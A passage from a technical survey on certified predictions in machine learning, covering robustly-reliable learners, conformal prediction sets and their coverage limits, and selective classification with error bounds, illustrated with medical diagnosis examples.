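| 7 or 8 | negative | 0 | 1 |

If no bad examples are allowed, labeling the new point negative adds two alternations, one on each side of it. Allowing more bad examples permits simpler rules, because the learner can treat isolated points as bad. If seven are allowed, it can treat every positive point as bad, and the simplest rule labels everything negative. The label therefore depends on how many bad examples the user thinks possible, which cannot be determined from the data.

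For any complexity limit $c$, the method certifies every input on which all rules that have complexity at most $c$ and make at most $b$ mistakes agree. As with elimination, no learner with this kind of guarantee can certify more. An attacker who can only add examples cannot shrink the set of inputs certified at the target function's own complexity, because the target function still makes at most $b$ mistakes and the added examples can only eliminate other rules.

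The number of examples needed grows roughly as $(b+1)c/\varepsilon$, where $c$ is the number of alternations in the target function and $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs left uncertified. The data must include at least $b+1$ points close to each alternation on both sides, so that no rule within the budget can move that alternation far. For three alternations and a budget of 10, the bound in the proof requires about 7,200 examples to certify 95% of inputs with 95% probability, if the alternations are not too close together.

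### Certificates that cost less than retraining

The generic method solves a new optimisation problem for every input, which can amount to retraining the classifier. For alternations, Blum and Saless avoid this by preparing tables in advance. The program works through the training points from left to right and records the fewest alternations needed to reach each point with a given number of mistakes, once for each label at that point. It then does the same from right to left. For each new input, it tries every way of dividing the $b$ mistakes between the two sides and picks the best. This takes a number of steps proportional to $b$, regardless of the size of the training set.

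Another measure of complexity uses distance and works with any number of measurements. A rule is simple at a given input if the nearest point with a different label is far away. The distance to that point is the local margin, and the complexity is 1 divided by it. Suppose the budget is one, the second-nearest positive example is at distance 1, and the second-nearest negative example is at distance 2. The learner outputs "positive", which is correct as long as the true label does not change within distance 1 of the input. Two positive examples lie within that distance and at most one of them is false, so at least one is truly positive, and the input must be too. The method only requires sorting distances, and it works for any number of labels.

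The global margin is stricter because it requires every training point, as well as the new input, to be far from the boundary. The program calculates how many examples would have to be false for a given margin to be possible. It links every pair of examples that have different labels and are too close together, then looks for the smallest set of examples whose removal breaks every link. With two labels, fast algorithms can do this and can update an earlier solution when a new input arrives. With three or more labels, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

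Blum and Saless acknowledge that their guarantees can take a great deal of computation in general. For a neural network, the program would have to find the simplest network that fits the data and gives the new input the other label. They offer no efficient way to do this, and it is not obvious what "simplest" should mean for a network with billions of parameters.

### Assuming that labels change gradually

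Another possible assumption is smoothness. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the probability of a positive label changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance between inputs (a Lipschitz condition). Patients with similar measurements then have similar risks, but two patients with identical measurements may still have different labels.

The algorithm divides the input space into equal cells and finds the share of positive examples in the new input's cell. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error and for how much the probability can vary within the cell. If 90% of the cell's examples are positive and the margin is 0.2, the score for "positive" is 0.7. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, at least 70% of patients with exactly these measurements are positive.

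This is close to what a doctor wants to know about one patient, but it requires a lot of data. In the blood-marker example, with cells 0.1 wide, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin for 1,000 patients is so large that the score is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.2 takes about 260,000 patients. With ten measurements instead of one, there would be ten billion cells of that width. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the margins become narrow for most inputs as the data grow, using cells of width $m^{-1/(8d)}$ for $m$ patients and $d$ measurements. But with a million patients and ten measurements, each cell would span 84% of the range of every measurement.

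The score is also more informative for some inputs than for others. In their example, half the inputs are packed into a small corner and the other half lie far apart. Labels cannot change between close neighbours, so one labelled input from the corner determines every label there, while one from the sparse half determines only its own. An average error rate would not show this difference.

Smoothness is not a weaker assumption than a threshold, because under a threshold rule the probability of a positive label jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, which violates the Lipschitz condition for every $\lambda$. But some assumption is necessary, as it is for a conformal guarantee that holds for each patient separately.

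A user may not need a guarantee for a single input. *Identifying regions of trusted predictions* (Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) also defines guarantees for a chosen region, such as patients in one age group, and for all inputs together.

### Can a user test the assumption?

Training data can refute these assumptions but cannot confirm them. If all the labels are right, the 16 points in Blum and Saless's example show that the true rule has at least seven alternations, but it could have nine. A sudden change in risk can also fall between two neighbouring patients, where a check for smoothness would miss it.

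Support for the assumed class has to come from knowledge of the subject. A physiologist may have good reasons to believe that risk rises steadily with some marker, or at least that it does not rise, fall and rise again. Certificates like those of Blum and Saless make it easier to judge whether such an assumption is plausible, because $c_{\text{high}}$ shows how complicated the truth would have to be for this label to be wrong. Nobody has comparable knowledge about which settings of a neural network's parameters are plausible.

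Few researchers have tried any of these methods on real data or deep networks. Wiener and El-Yaniv's medical experiments used small datasets and an approximation that lacks the guarantee. Khosravani's image classifier is one of the few attempts with neural networks, but it certifies only agreement.

A user can still check the certificates on new labelled examples. If the assumptions hold, no certified label is wrong, so a single error shows that the assumptions are false, provided the new label is right. If a hospital checks 1,000 certified diagnoses, drawn at random from its patients, and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of certified diagnoses are wrong, whether or not the target function is in the class. That figure is an average over the hospital's patients, and it holds only while new patients come from the same population.

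## What does a conformal prediction set guarantee?

Conformal prediction, like the hospital's check, relies on held-out examples instead of a hypothesis class. It guarantees that, on average, its sets contain the true label in at least a chosen percentage of cases, such as 90%.

Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the most common version, split conformal prediction, in 2002. It has four steps:

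1. Train any model on one part of the labelled data.
2. Give each of the $n$ examples in the calibration set a score that measures how badly its true label fits the model. For a classifier, a common score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the label.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
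4. For a new input, score every possible label and return all those that score no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. Suppose a model sorts blood cells into nine types and the 90th smallest score is 0.70. The program then returns every type to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives a new cell a probability of 0.55 for monocyte, 0.35 for neutrophil and very little for anything else, the set is {monocyte, neutrophil}. A cell with a probability of 0.96 for one type gets a set containing only that type. If no type reaches 0.30, the set is empty, so it cannot contain the true label.

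The method also works when the answer is a number. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor telling a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. The score can be the distance between the predicted and the actual change, so the set is an interval around the prediction. Every patient then gets an interval of the same width, even if some patients are much harder to predict than others. Dividing the distance by an estimate of how much outcomes vary among similar patients gives wider intervals to the harder cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. The choice affects how informative the sets are, but the average guarantee holds for any score.

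### Why the set contains the true label

Suppose we also knew the new cell's true label and could compute its score, giving 100 scores in total. If the 99 calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 in 100. If it is among them, it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores, which is the threshold, so the program includes the true label in the set.

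In general, if no two scores are equal,

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1},$$

which is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by at most $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise the probability.

The $n+1$ counts the new example along with the $n$ calibration examples. With ten calibration examples, the program has to use the tenth smallest score as the threshold. The ninth is too low, even though 90% of the calibration scores are no higher, because the new score is among the nine smallest of all eleven only 82% of the time. With eight calibration examples, $k$ would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the program has to return every label.

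The proof uses exchangeability only once, to make every rank equally likely for the new score. The model may fit a cell from a clinic with a different stain worse than it fits the calibration cells. The new cell's score then tends to rank high, and the set misses the true label too often. Training the model on the calibration examples causes the same problem, because the model then fits them better than new ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in an exercise that even choosing between two finished models by their errors on the calibration set voids the guarantee.

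The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Suppose the model gives every label a random score between 0 and 1. The 90th smallest calibration score will be around 0.9, so each of the nine cell types has a 90% chance of being in the set. The set contains the true type 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but it holds 8.1 types on average and doesn't help identify the cell. A good model would achieve the same 90% with much smaller sets.

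### What one calibration set gives

The 90% is an average over both the new patient and the calibration examples, but a hospital usually calibrates its system once and then uses it on thousands of patients. The threshold from that calibration determines the share of future patients whose sets contain the true label, which may be above or below 90%.

If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and there are no tied scores, the coverage, meaning the share of new patients whose prediction sets contain the true label, follows a known distribution across calibration sets, whatever the model. With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, that distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets lead to coverage below 90%, and about 6% to coverage below 85%. Using the same threshold on more new patients does not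 raise its coverage.

A larger calibration set makes the coverage more predictable. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) reports that with 1,000 examples, about 96% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes 1,000 as enough for most purposes. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds that with 100 examples, coverage varies so much that the guarantee on average coverage is a poor guide to the coverage a user will get.

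These figures hold only if the examples are independent. The average guarantee needs only exchangeability, but exchangeable examples can all be unusual in the same way. The blood-cell study by Mehmood and colleagues used calibration images from only about six patients, so coverage could vary far more than it would with the same number of independent images.

A user can ask for a stronger guarantee: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the sets contain the true label for at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of future inputs. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that split conformal prediction provides this if it aims for a slightly higher coverage than the user wants. A simple rule is to replace $\alpha$ in the procedure with

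$$\alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

An exact calculation with the binomial distribution allows a smaller correction. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a program with 99 calibration examples has to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. With 999 examples, it has to use the 916th instead of the 900th. This guarantee has the same form as Geifman and El-Yaniv's. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies this guarantee when new inputs follow a different distribution from the calibration inputs.

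Split conformal prediction sets aside some labelled data for calibration that could have improved the model. Full conformal prediction uses all the labelled data for both training and calibration, which in general means refitting the model for every candidate label. It has the same average guarantee, but the stronger guarantee, which concerns coverage for a particular training sample, can fail badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a large sample, nearly one training sample in ten leads to sets that always miss the true label. Average coverage stays at 90% because the other training samples lead to sets that almost never miss it. They note that scores used in practice often behave much better.

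*Inductive randomness predictors* (Vovk, 2025) introduces a wider family of methods that, for independent examples, can strictly improve on every non-trivial split conformal predictor, though not by much.

### Why the guarantee cannot hold for every input

Even with a perfectly chosen threshold, the guarantee is still an average over patients. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose intervals are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25, which is possible if that group makes up no more than 5% of patients. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) make the same point about drug discovery, where intervals for how strongly compounds bind to a target could be too narrow for the most promising compounds.

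The ideal would be a coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for each possible input separately:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for (almost) every } x.$$

A guarantee conditional on a patient's measurements still averages over the calibration data and over patients with identical measurements, but no longer over different kinds of patient. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) prove that no useful method can give this guarantee for every distribution when inputs vary continuously. A method that did would produce intervals of infinite expected length for numerical answers. For classification, it would have to include each label, however implausible, with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

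The proof changes the distribution so slightly that the change can't be detected from the data. For a marker level of exactly 0.6005 and any label, say "negative", it constructs a second distribution that is the same as the real one, except that one draw in a billion is replaced by a negative patient at exactly that level. Because a level of exactly 0.6005 has probability zero in the original distribution, essentially every patient at that level in the second is negative. Under the second distribution, a method with the guarantee must therefore include "negative" in the set for 0.6005 with probability at least 90%.

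But a sample of 1,000 examples from the second distribution has at most a one-in-a-million chance of containing a replaced draw. Otherwise it looks just like a sample from the real distribution, so the method must include "negative" almost as often under the real distribution. Since we can make the replacement as rare as we like, the method must include "negative" just as often under both. The same argument works for "positive", for any other label and for any input that has probability zero.

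With nine cell types and $\alpha = 0.1$, a set must therefore hold at least 8.1 types on average, as many as with the model that scores labels at random. A method could achieve this without looking at data, by returning all nine types 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the result applies to every continuous distribution of inputs, including smooth and simple ones. A method that has to protect against a hidden exception at each input can't give small sets even when there are no exceptions.

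The elimination learner has the same difficulty when its hypothesis class contains every possible rule. Using a smaller class avoids the difficulty but requires assuming that the class contains the correct rule. Conformal prediction does not need this assumption and can still return small sets, because it does not guarantee anything about a particular input.

Vovk (2024), in *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness*, gives a simple example of the difference. Suppose that in 99 training examples the label always equals the input, and no input occurs twice. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, we can predict with 99% confidence that the next label will also equal its input, since a lone exception among 100 examples is equally likely to be in any position. If we instead treat the 100 inputs as fixed, as the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended, and make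 no assumption about how labels at different inputs are related, the training examples don't constrain the next label, because its input has not occurred before.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome at a given input. But if nearby inputs have similar distributions of outcomes, the coverage of Lei and Wasserman's method at each input approaches $1-\alpha$ as the data grow. For a finite sample, the method guarantees coverage only over regions of inputs.

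Barber and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee, in which the sets must contain the true outcome for at least 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is chosen. A simple way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of patients then get a set that misses the true outcome, and even if they all belong to one group with a 10% share, they make up only 5% of it. Sets with 99.5% coverage can be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, because one of the groups may consist of the patients for whom the sets do worst.

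### Guarantees for chosen groups

The obstacle disappears if the user chooses a limited number of groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, as with patients in different age bands, the program can compute a threshold for each group from that group's calibration examples, and the rank argument then applies within each group. Each group needs enough calibration examples. With $\alpha = 0.1$, prediction sets for a group with fewer than nine always contain every label, and Vovk's 2012 paper suggests avoiding groups with fewer than about 100.

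The groups can also be defined by the true label. To decide whether "spam" belongs in a message's prediction set, the program compares the message's score only with those of calibration messages that were spam. It decides on "email" in the same way, using genuine emails. Vovk tested this on 4,601 messages, with 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and a target error rate of 5%. Averaged over eight random splits, a single threshold missed the true label for 5.8% of messages (3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam). With a separate threshold for each label, the error rate was 5.1% for genuine emails and 5.2% for spam, and the share of messages that got both labels rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

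Overlapping groups are harder to handle. Alice, whose risk of death depended on the group chosen for her, might be a woman, over 70 and diabetic, and each of these groups could need a different threshold. Barber and colleagues propose using the highest threshold among all the groups a patient belongs to, and show that this can work well if the collection of groups is simple, as measured by its VC dimension. For groups of similar patients, defined by distance across ten measurements, the VC dimension is 11. Ignoring constants, their result then requires well over 10,000 calibration patients if the smallest group makes up 10% of patients. Gibbs and colleagues object that the method can be impossible to compute in practice and that its intervals can be far wider than necessary.

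In their own method, the threshold depends on the input. For women and people over 70, it could be a base value, plus one amount if the patient is a woman and another if the patient is over 70. The program sets these amounts by quantile regression, which aims to place 90% of the scores in each group at or below the threshold. It repeats the fit for each candidate label, including the new patient with the score that label would give. A label stays in the set if its score is no higher than the resulting threshold.

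This guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every listed group. If the scores vary continuously, coverage in a group with share $p$ exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $g/((n+1)p)$, where $g$ is the number of groups. With $\alpha = 0.1$, five groups and 999 calibration patients, coverage in a group with a 10% share is therefore between 90% and 95%.

Groups are a special case of a more general idea. Suppose $f$ gives every input a weight, and $\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}$ is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 if it does not. Coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$ at every input if and only if

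$$E\Big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] = 0$$

for every possible $f$. Gibbs and colleagues require this only for a family of weights that the user chooses. A constant weight gives the ordinary average guarantee. A weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage in that group, and a smooth bump gives coverage for patients near a certain input. Non-negative weights also describe a change in the mix of patients. If the weight for people over 70 is twice that for everyone else, the guarantee covers a hospital where they are twice as common relative to other patients, provided that patients with the same measurements have the same distribution of outcomes.

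The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit of the quantile regression, moving the threshold function slightly in the direction of any $f$ in the family cannot reduce the loss. If we ignore scores exactly on the threshold, this means that the examples with scores above it carry a share $\alpha$ of the total $f$-weight. The new example enters the regression in the same way as the calibration examples, so by exchangeability the same balance holds for it on average.

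A richer family brings the guarantee closer to a guarantee for each input, but it needs more data. If the threshold function has as many adjustable parameters as examples, it can match every score exactly, and the program returns every possible answer. Gibbs and colleagues can restrict how freely the function varies. Coverage may then fall below $1-\alpha$ for some weights, but the method can estimate by how much.

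*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that users often don't know which family of changes to expect, and that the stronger guarantee can make the sets larger and less useful. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to weights and groups that depend on both the input and the label, such as women with melanoma. Its guarantee holds with high probability over the calibration data, up to an error that shrinks as the calibration set grows.

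Guarantees for women and for people over 70 don't imply a guarantee for women over 70. The user has to list that group too. Each guarantee holds on average over a group's members, so the user has to decide which groups matter for Alice.

### Does a set with one label certify that label?

Conformal prediction leaves a label out of the set when its score is higher than the threshold, and true labels score above the threshold about 10% of the time. The set {monocyte} therefore doesn't prove that the cell is a monocyte, though a doctor may well take it as proof. It would be proof if the elimination learner had ruled out every other label and its assumptions held.

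In the blood-marker example, suppose that levels above 0.92 are harmless and the model is the rule "positive from 0.5 upward". A label scores 0 if it agrees with the rule and 1 if it does not. Among 999 calibration patients, about 80 have levels above 0.92, and their true labels score 1. Nearly all the others score 0, so the 900th smallest score is almost certain to be 0. Each new patient's set then contains only the label that the rule gives. These sets contain the true label for about 92% of patients, more than the promised 90%, but they are wrong for every patient above 0.92. This happens even though all the assumptions of conformal prediction hold, whereas the robustly-reliable learner can make the same mistake only when its assumptions fail.

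The average guarantee limits how often one-label sets can be wrong, but the limit is looser when such sets are rarer. With $\alpha = 0.1$, at most 10% of all sets miss the true label. If half of all sets contain one label, up to 20% of those one-label sets can be wrong. If only a tenth contain one label, all of those can be wrong. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) compares two systems, each with two classes and 90% coverage. The first gives one correct label to 80% of patients, one wrong label to 10% and both labels to the remaining 10%. The second gives both labels to 90% of patients and one wrong label to the rest, so all its one-label sets are wrong.

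Real classifiers rarely behave like the second system. Mehrtens and colleagues examined how classifiers behave on medical images, using two datasets. HAM10K contains skin images of seven conditions, and CAMELYON17 contains tissue slides from five clinics, which they cut into small patches with or without tumour. They trained five neural networks on each dataset, which labelled about 78% of the skin images and 98% of the tissue patches correctly. For each network, they drew ten random calibration sets of 500 skin images or 1,000 tissue patches and averaged the results.

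On test images from the same source as the calibration images, the sets reached the target coverage overall, but coverage differed between skin conditions. It was above the target for harmless moles, known as nevi, and below it for all six other classes, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The surplus on moles made up for the shortfall on the other classes, though a doctor would want higher coverage for cancers than for harmless moles.

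One-label sets for the skin images contained the true label more often than the target required. Mehrtens and colleagues do not attribute this to conformal prediction, because the network's most confident predictions tend to be its most accurate with or without a conformal threshold. They criticize several studies for using one-label sets to select reliable predictions, since conformal prediction does not control how accurate those predictions are or how many there will be. They recommend selective classification instead, because it directly sets an error target for the accepted predictions.

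They also doubt that sets are very useful when there are few classes. With two classes, the set {benign, malignant} gives a doctor no information. Grouping the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant did not help, because most sets then contained conditions of both kinds. Aiming for higher coverage made one-label sets even rarer.

The guarantee failed when Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated the tissue classifier on images from three of the five clinics and tested it on images from the other two, where coverage fell below the target. It also failed on images from the original clinics when the researchers changed the proportion that showed tumours. Average coverage drops when a class with lower coverage becomes more common, and this is easy to overlook because each image still looks like those in the calibration set. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored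 coverage there, but someone has to label new images for each new setting.

Most of these criticisms concern a use the sets were not designed for. Angelopoulos and colleagues say the purpose of conformal prediction is to measure how uncertain a model is, and a person can use that information without treating any set as a diagnosis. The set {nevus, melanoma} gives a dermatologist a reason to take a biopsy, whereas the single label "nevus" would not. For this use, a set with several labels can be more helpful than an abstention because it also shows which possibilities remain.

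The dermatologist then needs to know how often the sets leave out melanoma when it is present. Overall coverage doesn't give that rate, but using a separate threshold for each label limits it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of melanomas get a set without melanoma in it, on average over calibration sets. This holds even if melanoma becomes more or less common, provided that melanomas still look the same. The calibration set has to contain enough melanomas, and getting enough examples is difficult for rare conditions. Mehrtens and colleagues add that if a hospital has that many labelled images, it might do better to train the classifier on them.

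Even with such a guarantee, a one-label set is not a certificate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the program uses separate thresholds for "ill" and "healthy" with $\alpha = 0.05$. On average, up to about 50 of the 990 healthy patients could get the set {ill}, while at most 10 ill patients can get it. Most patients with the set {ill} could therefore be healthy. The set {healthy} is much safer, because on average at most one ill patient in twenty gets it.

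Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, observe that conformal sets of language model answers to open-ended questions are often uninformative, because the number of possible answers is unlimited. Even when a method keeps the set to a moderate size, somebody has to choose one answer from it. The guarantee covers the set as a whole, so the chosen answer may be wrong even when the set contains a correct one.

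## What does selective classification guarantee about the predictions it accepts?

Selective classification guarantees a limit on the error rate among the single answers that a system gives, which a conformal set does not. A selective classifier is an ordinary classifier $f$ with a rule for when to abstain. Two numbers measure its performance:

$$\text{selective error} = P\big(f(X) \ne Y \mid \text{accepted}\big), \qquad \text{acceptance rate} = P(\text{accepted}).$$

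The rule for accepting a prediction usually compares a confidence score, such as the probability a neural network gives its top label, with a threshold. A developer wants to accept as many predictions as possible while keeping the selective error (the error rate among accepted predictions) below a target such as 5%. But the developer can only estimate this error from a limited number of labelled examples.

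### How to certify a threshold

Suppose a hospital has a trained classifier and a calibration set of 1,000 images. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier accepts 600 of them and mislabels 15, a selective error of 2.5%. The error rate on future images may be higher than 2.5%, because the hospital may have been lucky with these 600. A standard method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 gives an upper limit. For $E$ errors among $n$ accepted examples, the limit is the value of $b$ that solves

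$$\sum_{j=0}^{E} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of at most $E$ errors in $n$ independent predictions that are each wrong with probability $b$. With 15 errors in 600 predictions and $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is about 3.8%. If the true selective error were 3.8%, only 5% of samples would contain 15 or fewer errors, and if it were higher, even fewer samples would. So $b$ is below the true selective error for at most 5% of samples.

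This limit is never zero. With no errors and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about $3/n$, which gives the 0.3% for the hospital that checked 1,000 certified diagnoses. The elimination learner can rule out errors altogether, but only by assuming a hypothesis class.

The calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. If a developer tries many thresholds on the same images and keeps the lowest one that passes, it is more likely to have passed by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore limit the number of attempts and make each test stricter. Their program first tests the threshold that accepts the more confident half of the images. If the upper limit on the error rate is below the target, the program tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. This takes $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps for $m$ images. For 1,000 images that is ten steps, so the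 program uses $\delta/10$ in each step, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability for the whole search.

For the 600 images with 15 errors, this raises the limit from 3.8% to 4.6%, which still meets a 5% target. If a lower threshold accepts 800 images, 32 of them mislabeled, the observed error rate is 4% but the limit is 6.1%, so the program rejects this threshold.

The proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search picks later thresholds based on earlier results on the same labels. A stricter correction would divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds the search could have reached.

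*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that avoids this problem and needs no correction for the number of thresholds. The developer orders the thresholds beforehand from strict to lenient, and the program tests them in that order until one fails, then uses the last one that passed. It can end up with a threshold that violates the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The drawback is that one unlucky failure early on ends the search.

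### An early result and its assumptions

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time. They used about 25,000 images to set the threshold and as many again to test it. An answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. With a target error rate of 2% and $\delta = 0.001$, the system accepted 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. When only the best guess counted, it accepted 26% at the same target.

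The guarantee holds for any hypothesis class and any classifier, good or bad, and the confidence score can be any function of the input. Even a random score gives a valid limit, but the selective error is then the same at every threshold, so a classifier that is wrong 25% of the time could never meet a 2% target.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and future inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution, whereas conformal prediction needs only exchangeability for its average guarantee. The binomial formula treats every image as independent evidence, so if the images come from only a few patients, as in the blood-cell study, the limit can be far too low.

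The developer must also make certain choices before seeing the calibration labels. Priye and colleagues list the score, the order of the thresholds, any division of inputs into groups, and the population the certificate is about.

### One group can do far worse

Suppose a classifier labels patients positive when their blood-marker level is 0.5 or higher, but levels above 0.97 are harmless. Its confidence score is the level's distance from 0.5. If it accepts every patient, it is wrong about 3% of them. A developer who tests only this acceptance threshold on 1,000 patients and finds 30 errors gets an upper limit of about 4% on the error rate, which meets a 5% target. The certificate is true, but the classifier is wrong about every patient above 0.97, and it is most confident about these patients.

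Abstaining more often increases the selective error in this example. If the classifier accepts only the 30% of patients whose scores are furthest from 0.5, it still accepts everyone who scores above 0.97, and its selective error rises to 10%.

As with conformal sets, a low average error can hide a group whose predictions are always wrong. Certifying each group separately, with its own threshold, addresses this but takes more labelled data. Priye and colleagues calculate how much for an example in which the selective error in each group must be at most 10% (a precision of at least 90%) and the chance that at least one certificate is false must be at most 5%. The table shows how many accepted calibration examples each group needs for an 80% chance of getting its certificate.

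| Number of groups | True selective error | Accepted examples per group | Accepted examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

With the 179 accepted examples in the first row, the binomial limit is below 10% only if the classifier makes at most 11 errors. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% makes about nine errors on average, and 11 or fewer about 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, the hospital gets no certificate, even though its classifier's true error rate is half the 10% allowed.

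With fifty groups, each test has to use $\delta = 0.001$ instead of 0.05 to keep the chance of any false certificate at 5%. The stricter test needs only two and a half times as many examples per group, because the probability of a very lucky sample falls exponentially as the sample grows.

Proving that a classifier meets its target error takes many more examples when its true error is close to the target. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so distinguishing 9% from 10% takes at least 25 times as many examples as distinguishing 5% from 10%. A developer whose classifier only just meets the target may never be able to prove that it does.

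The table counts accepted examples, so rare groups need far more labels than it lists. If a group makes up 1% of patients and the system accepts half of that group, a random sample needs about 90,000 labelled patients to include 450 accepted ones from the group.

The developer could merge groups to need less data. Priye and colleagues looked for the mergers that would let a system answer the most inputs under a certificate. In simulations using the true error rates, the best mergers raised the share of inputs answered by 16 percentage points on average, compared with simply making the groups similar in size. With error rates estimated from data, the gain was only 0.5 points, because the program tended to choose mergers that looked good by chance. Using separate data to choose among candidate mergers raised the gain to 6 points.

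However, like a certificate for the whole population, a certificate for a merged group can hide a high error rate on one part of it, such as melanomas in a group that also contains harmless moles. For requests to a home assistant, allowing mergers only within the same area of use reduced the certified share by 17 to 25 points.

The difficulty also depends on the precision target. In another of their tests, a language model chose which software tool to call. The system could certify the calls at a target of 70%, but at 90% it had to abstain on almost every call.

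A limit on selective error doesn't restrict whom the system turns away. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service or hide errors while its accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could make its model report low confidence for applicants it would rather not serve, and the model's decisions on the remaining applicants could still meet the error target.

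### What limits the ranking

Any score gives a valid limit, but a better score lets the system accept more predictions. The ideal score would rank every correct prediction above every incorrect one. If a classifier labels 80% of inputs correctly, a system with this score could accept 80% of the predictions without error. If it accepted 90%, eight in nine of the accepted predictions would be correct.

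Real systems fall short of this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the shortfall to five sources. Some labels are unpredictable from the input. The model may be too simple to capture the true pattern. The score may rank inputs in the wrong order. A finite sample makes both the threshold and the measured error imprecise. Finally, training may be imperfect, or the data may change after deployment.

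At an acceptance rate of 60%, for example, the ranking error is the average chance of a correct answer among the 60% of inputs where the classifier is most likely to be right, minus the same average among the 60% that the score selects.

Developers often recalibrate confidence scores so that predictions scored 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. This makes the scores easier to interpret but does little to improve the choice of which predictions to accept. Suppose recalibration turns every 0.9 into 0.7 and every 0.8 into 0.6. The order stays the same, so a system that accepts the 60% of inputs with the highest scores accepts the same inputs and makes the same errors. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can change the order slightly when there are several classes. Rabanser and Papernot find that it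 improves calibration but not the ranking.

A better ranking requires new information about which predictions are likely to be wrong. This can come from disagreement between separately trained models, or from a second model that uses the network's internal features instead of only its final score.

The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet: the probability of the top label, and how much that probability varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. With 60% of images accepted, the network's best guess was wrong on about 10% of them with the first score and over 20% with the second. On the smaller CIFAR datasets, the two scores did almost equally well.

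### Combining abstention with prediction sets

A natural way to combine conformal prediction with selective classification is to compute a conformal set or interval for every input and abstain when it is large.

*Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) shows how rejecting uncertain predictions can fail when the answer is a number, such as a child's bone age estimated from an X-ray. The paper's model gives a best estimate and an interval around it. Across 18 datasets, a wide interval was a good sign that the best estimate was far off, but a poor sign that the interval had missed the true value. When an interval that missed was compared with one that did not, the one that missed was wider only about 38% of the time. A system that rejects wide intervals therefore rejects many that contain the true value and keeps some narrow ones that miss it.

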